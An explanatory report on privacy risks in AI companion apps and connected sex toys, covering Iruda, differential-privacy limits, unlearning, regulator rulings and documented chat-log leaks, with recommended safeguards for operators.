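No public case shows a companion's language model reproducing a real user's intimate chat from its trained parameters. The closest case is Iruda, a South Korean chatbot that gave out real people's private information in early 2021. Its design offers a simpler explanation for the disclosures than memorisation.

Iruda's maker, Scatter Lab, also ran the apps Text At and Science of Love. Science of Love users submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, a messaging app, and paid for an analysis of how much affection the other person felt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Iruda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. Scatter Lab also put 100 million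 messages written by women in their twenties into a database, and programmed Iruda to answer by selecting one of them.

The Korea Times (2021) reported that Iruda's answers contained app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. Asia Economy's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)* reported that some users said Iruda replied in a tone similar to an ex-partner's when they mentioned that person's pet name. A chatbot that sends out stored messages can do all of this without having memorised anything. Scatter Lab had also posted training data on GitHub, a code-sharing site, alongside its models. The 1,431 KakaoTalk messages it posted revealed 22 first names, 34 locations and people's relationships.

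For product designers, the lesson of Iruda is never to serve one user's words to another, whatever the model has learned. The lack of a confirmed case of memorisation is less reassuring than it seems. If a companion repeated somebody's confession, the user would probably take it for fiction, and the person who wrote it would not see it. Only the operator could check the reply against its logs, which it may have deleted by then.

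### Differential privacy and the problem of the unit

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a trained model. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible trained models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. The procedure includes randomness, so the same data can produce different models. Under the inequality, adding or removing one record barely changes the odds of any outcome. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a tighter limit. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, often one in 100,000.

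The formula limits how sure an attacker can become that a certain message was in the training data. If the attacker starts out 50% sure, and we ignore δ, examining the model can raise that to at most about 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5.

Engineers usually achieve the guarantee by limiting how much any single example can adjust the parameters during training, which is called clipping, and then adding random noise to the combined adjustment. Noor and colleagues compared ordinary training, clipping alone, and the full method at ε = 5. The first two number columns below give the lowest tested frequency at which a model reproduced at least half of the planted secrets. The last two give its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, where random guessing scores about 33%.

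| Model | Half leaked, ordinary training | Half leaked, clipping only | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 occurrences | 50 occurrences | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached | 54% | 32% |

With the full method, none of the models reproduced any secret at any frequency in 9,600 attempts. After ordinary training, they reproduced secrets in 2,231 of 9,600 attempts, or 23%. Clipping alone gave uneven protection, and for Gemma-3-1B it raised extraction from 61.7% to 83.3% when a secret occurred 50 times.

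Differential privacy greatly reduced the models' ability, and VaultGemma did no better than guessing. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* also found that differential privacy was unstable and tended to degrade the model, though it sometimes prevented leaks better than other methods. A companion persona may still work with some loss of logical accuracy, but neither study tested companionship.

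Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, yet after ordinary fine-tuning the model reproduced 45.8% of the secrets that occurred 50 times in the fine-tuning data. The privacy guarantee covered the pretraining data but not data that a later developer added. An operator therefore cannot protect its users' chats just by choosing a base model that was pretrained with differential privacy.

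#### One message or one person?

The definition protects one record, so the strength of the protection depends on what the operator counts as a record. If a record is one message, the guarantee compares a model trained with that message to one trained without it. A person who sent many messages gets much less protection, because the inequality must be applied once per message and the limits multiply. For k messages, ε rises to as much as k × ε.

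If the guarantee is ε = 1 per message, the limit for a user with 107 messages can weaken to as much as ε = 107, which raises the factor e^ε from 2.7 to about 3 × 10⁴⁶. A user of the imaginary service from the previous section, who sends 50 messages a day, reaches 107 messages early on the third day.

The allowance δ grows too, to as much as k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ for k messages. With ε = 1 and a starting δ of one in 100,000, it passes 1 at the eleventh message, and from then on this calculation gives no guarantee. These are worst cases, and a more careful analysis can sometimes prove a better limit. But a company that advertises "ε = 1" without naming the unit, such as one message or a user's whole history, tells its users almost nothing about how well they are protected.

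The same reasoning applies to Noor and colleagues' result. Their guarantee covered one training example, so for a secret that occurred 50 times the formal limit was as weak as ε = 250. It is encouraging that the models did not reproduce those secrets under the attacks Noor and colleagues tried, but the mathematics does not guarantee this. They note that a stronger attack might find something.

Operators can instead apply differential privacy to each user as a whole, which is the only version worth advertising for intimate conversation logs. The two datasets in the definition then differ by everything one user wrote, and the training procedure caps each user's total influence. This requires more noise or many more users, and it usually means limiting the number of messages taken from each user.

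Even user-level differential privacy can give weaker protection to people who never opened an account. If a woman's husband, sister and colleague all discuss her with their AI companions, information about her appears in three users' records, and the limit on what the model can reveal about her is up to three times weaker. Differential privacy also does not stop the employees and contractors who prepare the chats for training from reading them, since it restricts only what the finished model can reveal.

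### Filtering, invented chats and unlearning

#### Removing names

Luka told the Garante that it did not use personal data to develop its model, because it first stripped out names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and identification numbers. Such filters are worth having, but they miss some personal data. If one in 20 of the imaginary service's 5 million daily messages contains a name, a filter that catches 99% of those messages would still miss 2,500 a day.

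The text that remains after names are redacted can also identify people. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* cites research in which attackers used the context to reconstruct redacted names with high accuracy. "My sister, who runs the only bakery in the village, doesn't know I had the abortion" contains no name, but many people in the village could work out who wrote it. Removing the sister and the bakery as well would remove most of what made the conversation useful for training.

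#### Training on invented conversations

An operator can avoid training on real logs by having a language model write conversations between invented users and the persona. But if that model was itself fine-tuned on users' chats, it may copy pieces of them into its output, and the next model can memorise the copies. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on generated text made personal data easier to extract.

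The safer way to generate synthetic conversations is to start from written descriptions of imaginary people and use no user logs at any stage. Alternatively, the operator can train the generator with user-level differential privacy, and the same guarantee then covers everything it writes. Invented users tend to be tidier than real ones, so human writers should add the digressions, slang and sudden changes of mood that a generator leaves out.

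#### Why deletion does not reach the model

A database stores each message in a particular place, so the message can be deleted. Training a model on that message shifts a great many parameters slightly, and every later example builds on the result, so the message's contribution cannot simply be subtracted afterwards. If a user deletes their account the day after a training run, their messages are removed from the database but still influence the model.

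Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, but later training can sometimes bring back an answer the model has stopped giving. Li and colleagues studied a related kind of forgetting in six models that had learned people's email addresses, then become worse at recalling them after training on unrelated text. Further fine-tuning, without any genuine private records, raised recall by 6 to 21 percentage points.

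This gain depended on earlier exposure to the addresses. The same adjustment raised recall from 42% to 63% in a model that had once seen them, but had no effect on a matched model that had never seen them. It recovered much less after deliberate unlearning, or when the pairings were random and a model could not partly guess them. Unlearning seems to help, but Li and colleagues also cite research in which ordinary later fine-tuning reversed it. A companion company that updates its model every few weeks would have to repeat the extraction tests after each update.

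Retraining without the deleted data is the dependable remedy, and an operator can plan for it at little expense. Noor and colleagues used a common technique called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and stores everything learned from the new data in a small set of added parameters. An operator using LoRA can discard those parameters and train new ones on the logs it still holds. If it does so every month and destroys the old versions, a user's deletion takes effect in the model within about a month. This works only if the original model was never trained on the chats.

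Developers sometimes have to discard a whole model. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reported that Scatter Lab had decided to discard Iruda's conversation model along with its database. South Korea's regulator can also require a company to destroy a model. In a later payments case, the PIPC (2025) ordered Alipay to destroy a scoring model built on personal information that users had not agreed to share.

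### What companion companies tell their users

Users often can't tell from a companion app's terms and privacy policy whether their chats become training data. Rauh and colleagues read these documents, as they stood in late 2025, for the five companion apps with the most users (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). They found it ambiguous whether the companies could train models on conversations.

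Linky and Nomi both reserved the right to use data for "any purpose", which Rauh and colleagues consider incompatible with the European rule that a company must state what it wants data for. HiWaifu told users that by subscribing they would help improve its language models, but did not make clear what happened to the chats of people who did not subscribe. Its terms were also ambiguous about sharing messages with other companies.

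None of the five firmly promises not to train on intimate chats, though this doesn't prove that any of them does. Even a firm promise might not last, because Linky, Nomi, HiWaifu and Paradot all stated that changes to their terms would apply immediately and without notice. A company could therefore train on something a user confided under an earlier policy.

#### The Replika decision

Replika is the only one of the five apps whose training practices a regulator has publicly examined. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for breaking European data protection law. The ruling was narrower than people often suggest when they cite the fine as a penalty for training on users' chats.

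The Garante assessed Replika as it stood on 2 February 2023, the day it ordered a temporary block on the service in Italy. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each of its uses of personal data, including developing its model. The privacy policy then in force did not distinguish between running the chatbot and developing the model. Luka later produced an assessment that relied on "legitimate interest", a ground that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people. The document was undated and unsigned, and it omitted the three-step argument this ground requires. The Garante also faulted the policy for not giving retention periods and the service for not checking users' ages.

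Luka did not respond to the formal accusations. By February 2024 it had added the missing legal bases to its policy, although the Garante noted that the policy still gave no retention periods.

The Garante left the question of whether Luka may lawfully train on its users' conversations to a separate investigation, which it announced in a press release, *AI* (2025). It asked Luka what data it had used to develop the model, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymized the data. A note on the release says an appeal against the decision was pending. The ruling does establish a minimum that any operator can act on. Before training on any data, an operator has to identify its legal ground for doing so and tell users in the privacy policy.

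### Testing the developers' case for real chats

Developers argue that a companion trained on real conversations sounds more like a person. According to Asia Economy's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, Scatter Lab promoted its collection of 10 billion KakaoTalk messages on these grounds and said the messages had improved the AI's performance. Its chatbot, Iruda, attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month.

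Iruda's popularity does not show that the private messages were responsible, since Scatter Lab offered no comparison with a similar chatbot built from other material. Iruda also produced racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Private conversations contain contempt as well as warmth, so a company that trains on them has to filter the contempt out. In 2021 a small company may have needed billions of messages to produce fluent small talk, but a current language model is fluent before a companion company trains it. The company only has to teach it a persona's manner, and a few thousand commissioned or invented conversations may be enough for that.

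Ratings from real users show which replies people like, but a "love" reaction doesn't show whether the reply was good for the user. Someone in an unhappy marriage may love being told that no one else understands them. An operator that wants ratings can store the reaction with the model version and the type of reply, and ask the user separately before keeping any of the conversation.

Developers have a better argument for training on intimate conversations when the purpose is safety. People in crisis rarely use the exact words that a keyword filter is set to catch, and invented examples may not reflect how a frightened teenager writes. Luka told the Garante that it used conversations reported by users to improve its models, although it also relied on public datasets designed for safety research. Using real examples for this purpose seems justified if users agree to submit them. The operator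 can use them to train a separate detector that outputs only a label, such as "possible self-harm". The detector can still reveal something about its training data, but it cannot reproduce a user's messages because it does not generate text.

All of these uses depend on consent, which is hard to obtain properly in an intimate product. Scatter Lab relied on a clause about "New Service Development" in the terms that people accepted when they logged in. South Korea's regulator ruled that accepting this clause was not explicit consent, because nobody could have foreseen Iruda from it. It fined the company 103.3 million won (then about $92,900) for this and seven other violations, or roughly 15 cents for each of 600,000 users.

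In June 2025, a Seoul court rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that the training counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded affected users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, or about $73 to $290. Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that Scatter Lab appealed the following month.

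People agree to terms before the relationship begins and confide more as it deepens, so an operator should ask about training separately from sign-up and show the exact conversation it wants to use. The companion should not make the request. When Ma and colleagues were recruiting interviewees, some people asked their AI partners whether to take part, and several declined as a result. A character with that much influence could also persuade a user to hand over a year of chats. Other people mentioned in the chats have no say either way, which is a reason to reject training examples that are mainly about someone else.

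An operator that still believes it needs real conversations can test this before collecting them widely. It can fine-tune one version of the persona on commissioned and invented chats, and another on the same material plus chats from adult volunteers. Users can then compare the two over several weeks without knowing which is which. If they can't tell the difference, the operator has no reason to train on anyone else's conversations.

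## Securing the apps and servers that store the chats

Chats kept out of training can still leak from an operator's servers and users' phones. Strangers have been able to reach them through databases without passwords, access rules that let any account read every chat, and a supplier's open storage. An operator can guard against such leaks by requiring a login on every data store, limiting users to their own records, keeping secret keys out of the app, storing chats separately from users' identifying details, reviewing suppliers, and having outsiders test these protections.

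Hundreds of operators need to make these checks. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) found 489 apps in Apple's and Google's stores that advertised AI companionship.

### Why the faults lie in the wrapper

Because the wrapper stores the history, an intruder can get a user's old chats without ever sending the model a prompt.

Chat & Ask AI, a general assistant rather than a dedicated companion app, leaked in this way. In January 2026 a researcher who goes by Harry found that outsiders could read its stored conversations. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported his estimate of 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the open database was the app's own, and the leak required no fault in those models.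 According to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), the incident also exposed users of other apps by the same developer, Codeway.

The mobile security firm Oversecured audited companion apps in March 2026. *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) reports that "every vulnerability in this audit sits in the wrapper layer," meaning the software built around the AI model. The firm did not test the models, so it could not have found faults in them. Still, its explanation makes sense. Users trust the well-known company behind the model, while a much smaller company handles the logins and storage.

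*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) argues that assessing privacy requires following information through all of a system's components and over time. For example, an app can expose chats through an unsecured database even if its model never repeats its training data.

Model developers can make the same storage mistakes. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database containing chat histories open to the internet without a password (Fortune, 2025), and the search took only minutes.

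### A login on every data store

An operator should require a login on every system that holds or carries a chat, because a single system without one can expose the conversations. These systems include the main database, message queues, log indexes, file storage, backups, test copies and any server that runs a model.

Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps from the Hong Kong company Imagime Interactive, exposed their users' chats through a forgotten message queue. The queue ran on Kafka, software that carries data between the parts of a service. In late August 2025 the security news site Cybernews found the Kafka server open to anyone who had its address. An outsider could see what each user sent to which chatbot and what the chatbot replied, according to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*. Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of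 private chats and images* reports that the server exposed more than 43 million messages and 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 users, or roughly 100 messages per user.

The server also exposed purchase records, which showed that one user had spent $18,000, and login tokens. A login token is a string of characters that an app sends in place of a password, so an intruder who copies one may be able to take over the account. Closing the server does not disable tokens already copied, so the operator has to cancel every token and make users log in again.

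The leak from two AI companion apps would have been cheap to prevent. Securing a Kafka server mostly takes configuration changes, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025), and the apps had probably earned more than $1 million.

Photographs need their own access check. The Kafka stream carried links to users' pictures, and anyone with a link could open the file. An operator can make each link expire after a few minutes and work only for the account it belongs to, so that a leaked list of links soon becomes useless.

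Logs are also commonly left unprotected. In 2025 Cybernews found an open log server belonging to Vyro AI, the Pakistani developer of the chatbot apps Chatly and Chatbotx and the image app ImagineArt. The server was leaking 116 gigabytes of logs, including user interactions and login tokens, according to Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*. It held only a few days of logs, but new entries kept arriving from both the public service and the company's development systems. Developers can avoid exposing users through test systems by testing with invented conversations.

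#### Model servers

A company that runs an open model on its own hardware also has to secure the model server. In March 2025 the security firm UpGuard (2025) found about 400 internet-facing servers running llama.cpp, free software for running these models. On 117 of them, anyone could read users' prompts through a debugging feature. The software's documentation strongly advises against enabling that feature on a live service.

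Most of the 117 servers held nothing private. Fifty showed a standard test question about physics, and 44 had no prompt. Three ran long erotic role-plays. UpGuard recorded the prompts on two of those three for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved the sexual abuse of fictional children.

WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) reports that UpGuard could not tell which services the servers belonged to and that the data contained no usernames. The owners may have been hobbyists, so the finding is weak evidence about companion companies. It still shows that securing the chat database is not enough, because the same conversation reaches the model server as readable text. Operators can fix this by switching off the debugging feature and accepting connections only from their own systems.

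An operator can check this by listing every system that handles chats and then scanning its own internet addresses from outside its network. Any listed system that responds without requiring a login fails.

### Rules that limit users to their own chats

A login establishes who someone is, but the operator also has to decide what that person may read. Chat & Ask AI got this second step wrong, according to 404 Media. The app stored its data with Firebase, Google's storage and login service for apps, and anyone could become an "authenticated" user and read everyone else's stored chats. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes a similar weakness in Bondu's toy portal, where anyone with a Gmail account could read children's conversations.

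Malwarebytes describes the fault in Chat & Ask AI differently, as a database that anyone could access without logging in. Requiring a login would fix that fault, but not a rule that lets every account in.

The server should compare the account number on each requested record with the account making the request, and refuse access if they don't match. This check has to run on the server because an intruder can alter the app. An operator can test it by creating two accounts and trying to read each one's messages from the other. If even one message gets through, the check has failed. Staff tools should let a support agent open only one user's record at a time, for a stated reason, and the system should log each access.

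The size of this leak is uncertain. Harry copied and analysed a sample of one million messages from 60,000 users, but the totals for the whole leak are Harry's own figures. 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data* reports that Harry's public registry of leaking apps listed different totals, 406 million records from over 18 million users. A record need not be a message, which may explain why the registry's record count is higher than Harry's message count, but not why its user count is lower.

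Based on 404 Media's figures, the average user had 12 stored messages. Harry's sample of a million messages therefore equals the complete histories of about 83,000 average users. No ordinary account has a reason to read that much, so an alert for bulk reading is a useful second defence when an access rule fails.

#### How common the mistake is

*1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances* gives the best count of Android apps that expose user records through Firebase. In December 2025, the independent researcher MrBruh examined 1.5 million popular Android apps of all kinds. About 800,000 had usable Firebase settings, and 11,126 of those (1.4%) exposed user records. The rate among apps that store conversations must be higher, because many of the 800,000 used Firebase only to measure traffic.

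Harry reportedly found the fault in 103 of 200 iPhone apps, a far higher rate, but it is unclear how Harry chose the apps. In the registry, 196 of 198 listed apps exposed data, but that figure does not measure how common the fault is, because Harry built the registry to list leaking apps.

MrBruh also noticed that Firebase's control panel warns developers who open a database to everyone, but not those who open it to every signed-in user. Google replied that access is private by default, that customers choose the looser settings on purpose, and that it emails them weekly about both settings. Google also advises against them in its documentation. A developer who relies on the control panel alone could still miss the mistake that 404 Media describes.

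### Secret keys outside the app

A secret key identifies a developer to a model supplier or cloud host, as a password would. A key stored in an app does not stay secret, because every user's phone has a copy and anyone can extract it with ordinary tools. The key belongs on the developer's server. The app logs in to that server with the user's account, and the server adds the key when it passes the message to the supplier.

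Oversecured found two such keys in one chatbot app, a token for OpenAI's service and a private key for Google Cloud. Anyone with the token could send requests to OpenAI at the developer's expense. The Google key gave access to the developer's invoicing system. It might also have given access to users' conversations if the developer kept them in the same cloud project, but Oversecured did not show that this was the case.

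Using separate cloud projects for billing and chats would limit the damage from a mistake like this, as would giving each key only the rights it needs. The developer has to cancel the exposed key and issue a new one, because removing the key from the next version leaves it in older copies of the app. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025), a study of Android apps, argues that the problem arises partly because app makers lack a standard, secure way to connect to language models.

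#### The rest of the audit

Oversecured audited 17 companion and chatbot apps on Google Play. Biometric Update's *Aura breach and AI companion app flaws sharpen privacy fears* reports that the audit found 14 critical and 311 high-severity flaws. Ten of the apps had flaws that could expose users' conversation histories, including six in which such flaws were critical.

Several of the flaws were on the phone, where a well-protected server is no help:

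| Flaw | What an intruder could reach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The chat screen accepted code from other apps on the phone | Messages on the screen, with the ability to add fake ones | Refuse content from other apps |
| An app known for adult content let outsiders take its internal files | Saved chats, photos, voice messages and login tokens | Block outside access, keep fewer files and encrypt them |
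| Advertising software had access to the app's internal data | Stored conversations, by way of a malicious advert | Remove outside advertising code from the app |

The advertising flaw affected the most popular of these apps, which had more than 50 million installs. The developer may have exposed the chats by adding another company's code, even if it wrote its own carefully.

Oversecured sells automated scans of this kind and ends its post by offering a free trial, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. It withheld the apps' names because the flaws were still unpatched, which protects users from intruders but prevents others from checking the findings. The firm described what an intruder could do but reported no case of anyone doing it.

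The 17 audited apps had more than 150 million installs. SecurityBrief UK's *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (2026) reported this as 150 million people, but one person can install several apps and stop using them all. Because the audit covered only 17 popular apps, it can't show how common the flaws are among all 489. It is more useful as a list of flaws that developers can check for in their own apps with little effort.

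### Chats stored apart from identity

The first three checks keep intruders out. Separating chats from identity limits what they learn if they get in.

In April 2026, the database of MyLovely.AI, a service for generating explicit images and talking to AI girlfriends, appeared on a dark web forum. *My Lovely AI Data Breach* (2026), from Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details are in a known leak, lists about 106,300 email addresses. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that the leak also contained 113,000 explicit prompts, nearly 70,000 of which had a user ID attached. Anyone with the files could therefore connect about 62% of the prompts to particular accounts.

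Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* reports that the exposed files seem to include subscription details and content moderation reports. A moderation report may record an accusation that was never proved, so it needs stricter protection than an ordinary chat.

Storing chats under random numbers would not have helped MyLovely.AI's users if one stolen login also gave access to the table matching those numbers to names. That table needs its own login and, ideally, its own administrators. Engineers also have to keep names and chats separate when they make backups or export data for analysis.

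Profile fields can be as revealing as prompts. Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* (2026) describes a leak from another adult companion service that exposed 144,000 email addresses, display names, image prompts and a stated "preference" for "female" or "trans". An operator should store this preference with the character's settings, under the random number, and never beside an email address.

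A chat can often be traced to its user even without a name or email address. The Chattee and GiMe stream contained neither, but it included device identifiers and IP addresses, which identify internet connections. Attackers can often match these to names using older leaks, according to heise online. An operator can replace the device identifiers and IP addresses with a temporary session number before a message enters the queue.

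Deletion and encryption have to protect whatever users reveal in their messages, but a promise of encryption may cover only messages on their way to the server, which leaves any readable copy in the database unprotected. Muah.ai, a sexual companion service, advertised "encrypted communication" before a hacker stole its users' prompts in 2024, according to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024).

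### Suppliers that keep their own copies

302.ai resells access to other companies' models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. In October 2026 Cybernews reported finding 17.6 million of the company's files in a publicly accessible storage folder on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some containing dates of birth, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves.

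Some of the logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a prominent sex-doll manufacturer, which Cybernews did not name. Customers asking the company for help may well not have known that 302.ai existed. Even if the manufacturer had secured all its own servers, those conversations could still have been exposed. Cybernews thought the folder was probably open by accident but could not be certain. The leak did not show a breach at any of the model makers.

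The logs contained prompts and replies as well as times, model names and token costs. A reseller needs the token costs to bill its customers, but it has no obvious need to keep the text once it has delivered a reply. A companion company should ask any such supplier to stop storing the text, and should choose another if the supplier can't. It can also buy directly from the model maker, so that one fewer company handles the chats.

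The review should cover uploaded files too. Images, video and audio made up about 98% of 302.ai's folder by size. In 2024, researchers found 346,381 customer files in open storage at WotNot, which builds chatbots for other businesses. The files included identity documents and medical records, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* (2024).

Before signing a contract, the operator should ask what text the supplier stores, for how long, who can read it and which other companies receive it. It should ask the same questions about those companies. The contract should also set a deadline for the supplier to report a leak, so that the operator can warn its users.

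### Testing by outsiders

Outsiders found the open systems at Imagime, Codeway, Vyro, DeepSeek and 302.ai. Another outsider reached 13 million conversations from Eiliko robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). An operator can hire outsiders to look for similar weaknesses before launch and after each major change to the app, its storage or its suppliers.

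The testers should look for each of the faults above, both from the open internet and from an ordinary user's account. They should use test accounts wherever possible, because reading real chats invades users' privacy even when the researcher means well. Harry copied a million messages to study the leak, while MrBruh measured a much larger problem by counting records without opening them.

Security testing does little good unless someone acts on the findings. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the product's maker and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay, which works only if someone reads the report. Codeway fixed its apps within hours. According to Teiss, Cybernews reported the leak to Imagime on 5 September 2025 and also alerted a computer emergency response team on 15 September, and the server was closed on 19 September. Private messages continued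 to pass through the open server for those two weeks after the company had been notified.

Many developers never respond to security warnings. MrBruh sent warnings to the contact addresses of the apps in the Firebase survey, and 8,270 were delivered. A month later, 21 developers had replied and 228 databases were secure, less than 3% of the number of warnings delivered. An operator needs a published address for security reports and a named person who reads them every day and has the authority to shut down a leaking system at once.

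Researchers disagree about what to publish when a developer does nothing. Harry's registry names leaking apps until they are fixed. This puts pressure on developers and warns users, but it also shows thieves where to look, even though Harry restricts the most sensitive details. Oversecured withholds the names, which avoids that danger but leaves the users of 17 apps unable to tell whether to stop confiding in them. Naming an app without describing its flaw seems a reasonable compromise after a fair deadline, at least where the flaw is hard to find.

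### Exposed data and stolen data

Data is exposed when outsiders could have read it, and stolen when there is evidence that someone took it without permission. News reports often call both a breach, but the following table distinguishes them.

| Case | Cause | Data | Could it identify users? | Evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play model servers, March 2025 | Debugging feature open to the internet | 952 messages recorded in 24 hours | No usernames, though the text might | None reported |
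| Chattee and GiMe Chat, August–September 2025 | Message queue without a login | 43 million messages, 600,000 images and videos | Indirectly, through IP addresses and device identifiers | Unknown |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | Faulty database access rules | About 300 million messages, by the researcher's account | Complete histories, which may name people | None reported; the researcher copied a sample |
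| Cuties AI, reported March 2026 | Not public | Image prompts, links and profile details | Yes, through 144,000 email addresses | Posted on a hacking forum |
| MyLovely.AI, April 2026 | Not public | 113,000 prompts, image links and profiles | Yes, through email addresses and user IDs | Posted on a dark web forum |
| 302.ai, October 2026 | Open cloud storage, probably by accident | 17.6 million files, including 144,000 chat logs | Yes, in some logs | None found |

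The largest numbers in the table are for exposures, but the two thefts are probably worse for the people affected. MyLovely.AI's leak was a small fraction of the size of Chat & Ask AI's, but strangers already have the files and can link many of the prompts to email addresses. Malwarebytes tells users to expect blackmail attempts, though neither it nor Help Net Security reports an actual case.

Finding no evidence of misuse is more reassuring when the search was thorough. Specialised search engines had already indexed the Chattee and GiMe server before it closed, so others could easily have found it. We may never know whether anyone copied the messages. The researchers found no sign of malicious access at 302.ai, but outsiders usually can't see a company's complete access records.

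An operator can work out what an intruder took only if it was already logging access to the chats. For each request, the log should show the time, the account or address that made it, and how many records it returned, but not the messages themselves. The log should be on a separate system, so that an intruder who reaches the chats can't also erase it. It also needs to be kept longer than the chats, because thieves may publish data months after taking it. Have I Been Pwned's entry for Cuties AI dates the breach to March 2026 in one place and March 2025 in another. If the earlier date is right, a company that kept access logs for 90 days would have had none left from the time of the breach when the data appeared.

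## Securing connected sex toys and the accounts behind them

A connected sex toy depends on the same kinds of logins and servers as a chat app, but an intruder may also be able to operate the device while the user is wearing it. The maker therefore has to prevent unauthorized control of the device as well as protect the records of its use. In the most serious public cases, the weakness was in the account system.

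### The three links

Most toys connect by Bluetooth to a phone, which connects to the maker's server. A user can also let a partner elsewhere control the toy, with commands travelling through the server and the user's phone. Kaspersky's *What happens in the bedroom stays in the bedroom* reports that the app contacts the server even when someone uses only Bluetooth, so even a couple in the same room have account data that can leak.

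| Link | What it carries | What a failure can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Toy to phone | Motor commands, sensor readings | Control of one nearby toy |
| Phone to server | Logins, settings, records of use | Identity and use data, possibly for every customer |
| Partner to partner | Commands, messages, photos, video | Private messages, and control of the toy by the wrong person |

#### Toy to phone

The most common weakness Munro (2017) describes in *Adult IoT toys. Privacy invasion or worse?* is in pairing, the step in which a toy accepts a phone as its controller. Munro's employer, the security firm Pen Test Partners, found that most of the newer toys it examined had no PIN or a fixed one, and accepted connections whenever they were switched on. An attacker still had to be within radio range and could not connect while the toy was connected to its owner's phone.

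In 2021 the security company ESET studied two popular toys, the Lovense Max and the We-Vibe Jive. According to Ikon London Magazine, ESET found that an unpaired toy could bond with any phone or computer that tried to connect, without authentication. A maker can prevent this by requiring someone to hold down a button on the toy before it accepts a new phone.

#### Phone to server

Munro explains that a Bluetooth attack reaches one person at a time, whereas a server flaw can affect every user. The server may also hold a detailed sexual history. Emily Conway, who runs the toy company Dragon Toys, told Cyber Daily that these devices collect usage patterns, session lengths and preferred intensity (*Plugged in, turned on, and exposed*, 2026).

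Newer toys can also measure the body. Lovense's Glint senses skin contact and offers an optional session log, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Lovense Glint Is a Touch-Responsive Butt Plug for Couples* (2026). The $249 Devin vibrator is supposed to sense arousal and adjust AI audio stories to match, but SEXTECHGUIDE's *Devin AI Vibrator Uses Arousal Sensors to Steer Erotic Audio* (2026) reports that the company is still developing those features. A maker that stored such readings with the story would hold an intimate conversation log showing how the user's body responded to each line. The phone can instead use the readings to adjust the toy and then discard them.

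#### Partner to partner

Someone who gives a partner control of a toy consents only to that partner's touch. An intruder who takes over the partner's account gains the same control, and the wearer may not notice the change. Webcam performers can also let paying strangers operate their toys, as Ehrenkranz (2021) describes in *Privacy Not Included 2021*.

In a safer design, permission to control the toy would expire when the session ends, and the app would show the wearer who is in control and ask again before a new device takes over. Messages between partners need end-to-end encryption, in which only the two phones hold the keys. Kaspersky warns that without it, the maker, its employees, or anyone who breaks into the server may be able to read the chats.

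### How a username led to a Lovense account

Lovense has more than 20 million users, Greenberg reports in *Lovense Sex Toy App Vulnerability Exposed User Email Addresses*. In 2025 a researcher who goes by BobDaHacker, working with Eva and Rebane, found that a stranger could use a person's public username to access their account.

Lovense's software identified each account by its owner's sign-up email address. Kaspersky's *Lovense vulnerabilities* explains that when the researcher BobDaHacker turned off another user's notifications, the app's traffic contained that user's address. Engadget's *A Lovense security flaw may be letting people take over accounts* reports that BobDaHacker could convert any public username to an email address in less than a second, and that TechCrunch verified this. At one address a second, a script could have collected 86,400 in a day.

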